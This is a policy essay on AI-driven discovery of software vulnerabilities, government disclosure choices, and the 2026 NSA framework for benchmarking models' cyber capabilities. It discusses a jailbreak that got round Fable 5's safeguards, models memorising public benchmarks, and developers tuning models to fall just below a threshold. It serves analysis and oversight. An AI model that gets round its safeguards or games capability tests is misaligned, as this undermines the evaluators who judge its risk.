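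If attackers would also have used only 1.3% of the flaws without the search, the benefit in the example would be about 4, well below the harm. But attackers have less reason to use a flaw most users have already patched than a flaw nobody else knows about, so 1.3% is probably too low for flaws that defenders never find. Evidence of attacks also tends to appear late, and Glasswing began only in April.

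Estimates of attackers' speed conflict. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, even though the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. IAPS's average of 20 hours looks unrepresentative compared with either result. Attackers can apparently move much faster than they used to, but so far they have done so for only a small share of flaws.

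### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase can favour attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels.

A simplified version of the argument uses a program with 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of them, and the defenders patch everything they find. This leaves the attackers with 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defenders missed. If both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws and the attackers' finds stay usable, but if both search thoroughly, the defenders will have patched nearly everything the attackers find.

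The result changes if many systems don't get the patches. The last column of this table shows the result if half of all systems get them, counting a flaw that still works against the other half as half a flaw.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every system gets the patches | Usable flaws if half of systems do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
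| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If every system is patched, attackers do best when each side finds half of the flaws, and their advantage shrinks as both sides find more. If half of systems stay unpatched, attackers keep gaining as both sides get better at searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful claim that better searching eventually favors defenders therefore depends on patching improving too.

It also matters whether the supply of flaws runs out. Lbath and colleagues cite conflicting studies: one found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found that flaws in OpenBSD became rarer after years of audits. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models software that keeps changing with the equation

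dU/dt = η − d − χ

where U is the number of undiscovered flaws, η is the rate at which programmers and administrators introduce new ones, d is the rate of discovery, and χ is the rate at which flaws disappear for other reasons, such as the removal of old code. Discovery is proportional to U, and AI multiplies the rate.

Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a product, people find 10% of the undiscovered flaws each year, and χ is zero. The number of undiscovered flaws stays steady at 1,000, and people find 100 a year. If AI then makes discovery five times faster, people at first find 500 flaws a year, and the maintainers face five times their usual work. Over several years, the number of undiscovered flaws falls to 200, and discoveries and the maintainers' workload return to their usual levels.

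This surge is the main reason to expect a dangerous transition. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that defenders could be severely vulnerable until AI-based defences are fully in place, because attackers could move faster than defenders can respond using their old procedures. Anthropic also expects new risks while people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly, although it hopes software will eventually be much safer.

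Some evidence from 2026 fits this picture. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of serious flaws at least ten years old had become several times more common, as we would expect if AI were clearing a backlog of old flaws. Attacks have not accelerated to match, which counts against the most alarming versions of this picture, though the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn may be the start of such an acceleration.

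The long-term improvement isn't guaranteed either. CSIS cites experts who say over 10% of AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities. If AI doubled the rate of new flaws in the example, the number of undiscovered flaws would settle at 400 instead of 200.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, so a company can fix a flaw before releasing the product, without asking customers to install a patch or giving attackers one to study. In the worked example, the patched share would then be 100% and the benefit would be 20.

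Defenders also usually have more information. A company has its source code, design documents and test systems, and knows which parts handle passwords or payments, while an attacker may have only the finished program. Garrity therefore thinks giving defenders the most advanced models is more likely to help them harden software than to help attackers find the flaws first.

Companies that fix their own code have done much better than volunteer maintainers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic says customers of its code-scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, compared with 97 known patches for the open-source flaws it had reported by then. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier. The departments in the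 UK hackathons fixed all their critical flaws.

Defenders have much less of an advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read the same code. Volunteers maintain much of it, and companies that use it have to write their own patches or wait for the maintainers to release them. The advantage also depends on defenders getting the best models first and using the head start to find and fix flaws. A hospital that buys its software can't search the source code, so it depends on the maker to find flaws and on its own staff to install patches.

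### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A government that finds a flaw may prefer not to have it fixed, because the flaw can give it a way into foreign computers. As Herr and colleagues explain, US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a program's maker about a flaw or keep it secret ("equities" means the agencies' competing interests). Telling the maker means everyone can get a patch, but the government loses its way in. US hospitals and companies stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw if the agencies keep it secret.

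Under a charter the White House published in 2017, the board that reviews these cases includes intelligence agencies and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. The NSA, which has a strong interest in keeping some flaws secret, provides the secretariat.

The choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it depends heavily on how likely others are to rediscover it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last long enough, agencies acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose flaws the NSA holds. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rediscovery rate was as high as his team had found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine the decision more aggressively. Maintainers' experience with AI strengthens Herr's case, at least for flaws that a cheap model can find. A flaw that only an exceptional model can find may stay secret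 longer, which makes it more tempting to keep.

Secret flaws can also leak. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cites that year's WannaCry and NotPetya attacks as a reminder that criminals and hostile states can use the same flaws as US spies. Both attacks used an exploit that had been stolen from the NSA and published. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before WannaCry, but many organisations, including British hospitals, had not installed it.

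Other governments face the same choice. IAPS says China has a system for passing newly discovered flaws to the state, which either reports them to the software's makers or keeps them to use in attacks.

When a government finds a flaw with an AI model, the discovery does not automatically count as a defensive gain. Suppose the NSA finds 400 flaws in commercial software used on its classified networks. It could block the routes to those flaws on its own machines and tell nobody. If those machines were 1% of all the computers running the software, the benefit in the worked example would be 0.2 instead of 16.

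Mythos would also be useful for the NSA's spying. Axios reported in April that the agency was using the model mainly on its own environments, which does not rule out its use for spying but is not evidence of it. The public accounts of the classified test do not make clear whether the agencies told any software makers about the flaws Mythos found.

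## How test results become decisions about release and access

Once a government or company learns that a model can break into computer systems, someone has to decide who may use it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the NSA a central part in that decision. The order lets the US government ask developers for early access to their models but gives it no power to block a release. Ten days later, the government used export controls to restrict two models.

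### The executive order of 2 June

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities, so outsiders can't tell whether the benchmark measures finding flaws, exploiting them, avoiding detection or all of these.

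The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. Mingyan Liu takes it to mean both in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

Developers can then join a voluntary framework, under which they can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to these partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public might get the model months later or not at all.

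Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they can't refuse the NSA's assessment, a point made by Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute.

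As a defensive measure, Trump's order also calls for the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws, verify them and help distribute patches. He also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien quote Jam Kraprayoon, who warns that access alone won't make a hospital with a small security team safer, because it would also need tools that suit its work and people to install them.

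The order has no rule for weighing the capability that the benchmark measures against the defensive value that the clearinghouse pursues. Suppose a model scores well above the threshold and also finds 400 serious flaws for the clearinghouse in its first month. No official has to decide whether the flaws fixed outweigh the danger, because the order rules out mandatory licensing and leaves the release decision to the developer.

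Giving defenders the model first helps partly, but the order sets no minimum period for trusted partners. Thirty days is also short compared with how long patching has taken in Project Glasswing. Seven months after that project began, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

The framework may also not cover models that companies never release. Joe O'Brien of IAPS wants the NSA to benchmark these too, because companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before releasing them.

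### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

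The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) that worked on Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could use such techniques. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible concern about a China-linked group, but only anonymous sources support this.

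The dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards. Both sides already accepted that the underlying model was very good at hacking, so another capability test would not have settled the dispute.

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak had produced nothing unusual. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's only exploit demonstration. A result that weaker models produce just as easily has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is not evidence that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's special abilities. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

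In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, developers could hardly release any new models. The government might reasonably have worried that a narrow jailbreak meant the safeguards had larger flaws. In thousands of hours of trying, testers had not found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic conceded that someone probably would eventually.

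Security experts worried about the effect on defenders. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the controls, told Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Others suspected a political motive, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who blamed Anthropic and argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

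On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both versions four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which makes defenders' work harder.

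Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would score how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. The June jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. A government could use a similar scale to decide when to intervene, and developers would then know in advance what might lead to a ban.

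### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to show it only to participating companies. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) notes that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

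In August, officials were still working out with the participating companies how to disclose results, which metrics to use and when to begin, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies that had not attended a briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, relays critics' concern that the government could be quietly choosing who gets a head start.

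DiMolfetta reported that the White House also told major developers in August that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models. The order contains no such exemption. The NSA can download an open-weight model once its developer publishes it, but so can everyone else, so defenders get no head start. Developers also can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. The exemption may make little difference for Chinese developers, who are unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA anyway.

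The NSA has its own reasons for wanting the models it assesses. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models", though he didn't say whether any company had given the agency an unreleased one. DiMolfetta relays a New York Times report that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks. The agency was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A low threshold would bring more models into the early-access scheme, although nobody has shown that this influenced where the agency set it.

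As the NSA's role grew, the government's more public testing centre, CAISI, faced restrictions. In May it had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI has since published its comparison of Kimi K3 with American models, so the pause either ended or didn't cover Chinese models.

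Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Auditors could usefully check whether a company follows its own testing rules, but the companies still write those rules.

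### Whether the benchmark should be secret

One reason to keep the test tasks secret is that a realistic hacking task may contain an unpatched flaw, or a route into a network much like a real one, which attackers could copy. Another is that developers could train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident. Memorisation may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much better on ExploitBench's older, public flaws than on newer ones. If the pass mark were public too, a developer could tune a model to score just below it.

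The reasons for keeping test tasks secret apply much less to the rules of the test. The NSA could keep every task secret and still publish which skills it measures, how much help the model gets, whether the model's safeguards are on and what baseline the results are compared with. It could also explain how a developer can challenge the result.

At present a developer has no clear way to check the NSA's assessment of its model for mistakes. Under the order, agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A configuration mistake in AISI's Zero Energy range gave models more access than intended, but AISI disclosed it, so readers can allow for it. If a similar mistake in the NSA's test network caused a model to cross the NSA's threshold, the developer might never find out.

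The label has no legal penalty, so a wrongly labelled developer could ignore it. But the June directive showed that the government can restrict a model by other means, and an NSA label might make such a restriction more likely.

Critics who disagree about much else in AI policy object to the White House keeping its framework for evaluating AI models secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to a "hidden, black-boxed" process in which the public won't learn the criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)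 asks Trump to publish the framework. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the dispute has reached the courts.

As a compromise, Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, check the NSA's standards. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, so the tasks could stay secret, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, and the centres depend on government sponsors, including the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. The centres would probably catch technical errors, but might be less willing to say that the NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place.

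### How companies set their own thresholds

AI companies have their own rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in force in January 2026. Companies sometimes revise these rules substantially, so they may have changed since.

| Company and document | Level | What a model must be able to do |
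|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | Critical | Build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
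| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v2.2 | None listed | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do to a given kind of target, while Google's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add. OpenAI's are easier to test, because a cyber range can show whether a model completes an attack. Google's is closer to what people care about, but a company can't apply it without estimating who would use the model and what they could already do without it.

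None of these thresholds mentions defensive benefit. Google's wording could accommodate it, since fixing flaws before attackers exploit them would reduce the expected harm. Companies can also consider defenders when deciding who gets access to a model that has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the thresholds don't specify how many fixed flaws would justify a given risk of misuse.

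AI companies' risk thresholds are vague. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, which seems to meet OpenAI's "High" threshold if that network counts as "reasonably hardened". It might not count if a reasonably hardened network must have a security team. Magic, a smaller AI company, lists access to a major government's classified information among the signs of a critical risk. Mythos might have met that condition in the NSA's test, depending on whether access that the owner arranged counts.

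Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for comparing new models mainly with earlier AI models, because each new model can pass that comparison while the total danger keeps growing. They also object to treating a threshold as a yes-or-no line, because the evidence on either side is uncertain.

The problem extends beyond hacking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores reflect what companies wrote down, so a company could be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

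### The proposal to use Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the probability of harm with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities affect others. A set of probabilities describes how strong these effects are. The inputs can include test results, records of past attacks, academic research and expert opinion.

When data are scarce, researchers can supplement them with expert estimates, giving more weight to experts who are more confident. Suppose an expert estimates that a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a certain type of network, and researchers give this estimate the weight of ten trials. It then counts as two successes in ten. If the model succeeds in five of ten real trials, the combined estimate is seven in twenty, or 35%. If the expert's estimate had the weight of 40 trials instead, the combined estimate would be 26%.

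A small network for deciding on a release could have four quantities: whether the model can attack defended companies by itself, whether it succeeds in a test, whether its safeguards fail, and whether a serious attack follows within a year. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being capable before the test. A capable model would succeed 90% of the time and a less capable one 30%. After a success, the chance that the model is capable is

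(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

or 43%. The network then carries this change forward to the chance of an attack. Let that chance be 30% if the model is capable and its safeguards fail, 5% if it is capable and they hold, and 2% if it is not capable.

| Situation | Chance the model is capable | Chance safeguards fail | Chance of a serious attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 25% | 3.9% |
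| After a success | 43% | 25% | 6.0% |
| After a success, with better safeguards | 43% | 5% | 3.8% |

A company that accepts at most a 5% chance of a serious attack would withhold the model after the successful test, then release it once the safeguards had improved. Anyone who disagreed could say which number they thought was wrong, whereas a phrase such as "significantly enhance" is much harder to dispute.

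Current tests leave out many of the numbers such a network needs. The most basic missing number is how often a less capable model would succeed at the same test. If that rate were 80% instead of the 30% in the example, the same success would raise the chance of an attack only from 3.9% to 4.0%, and the company would release the model without better safeguards. The NSA's test of Mythos has no public baseline, so anyone entering its result in the network would have to guess this rate.

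To base release and access decisions on red-team results, researchers would have to estimate how well success on a test network carries over to defended companies, how many attackers would use the model, and how often its safeguards would fail against determined users. Tests provide some evidence about how well success carries over and how often safeguards fail, but very little about the number of attackers. Researchers would also have to avoid treating several successes on the same test network as independent.

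Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people, so they don't provide a ready-made network for break-ins. They expect early versions to be fairly small and to answer narrow questions. People would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is no wide agreement on that.

A Bayesian network could also include defensive benefit, which the executive order leaves out of its benchmark. Researchers could add a quantity for how many important flaws defenders had patched before release. If patching halved every chance of an attack in the example, the 6.0% after a successful test would fall to 3.0%, and the company could release the model without changing its safeguards. To justify a reduction that large, the company would need evidence that users had installed the patches and that attackers couldn't easily switch to other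 flaws.
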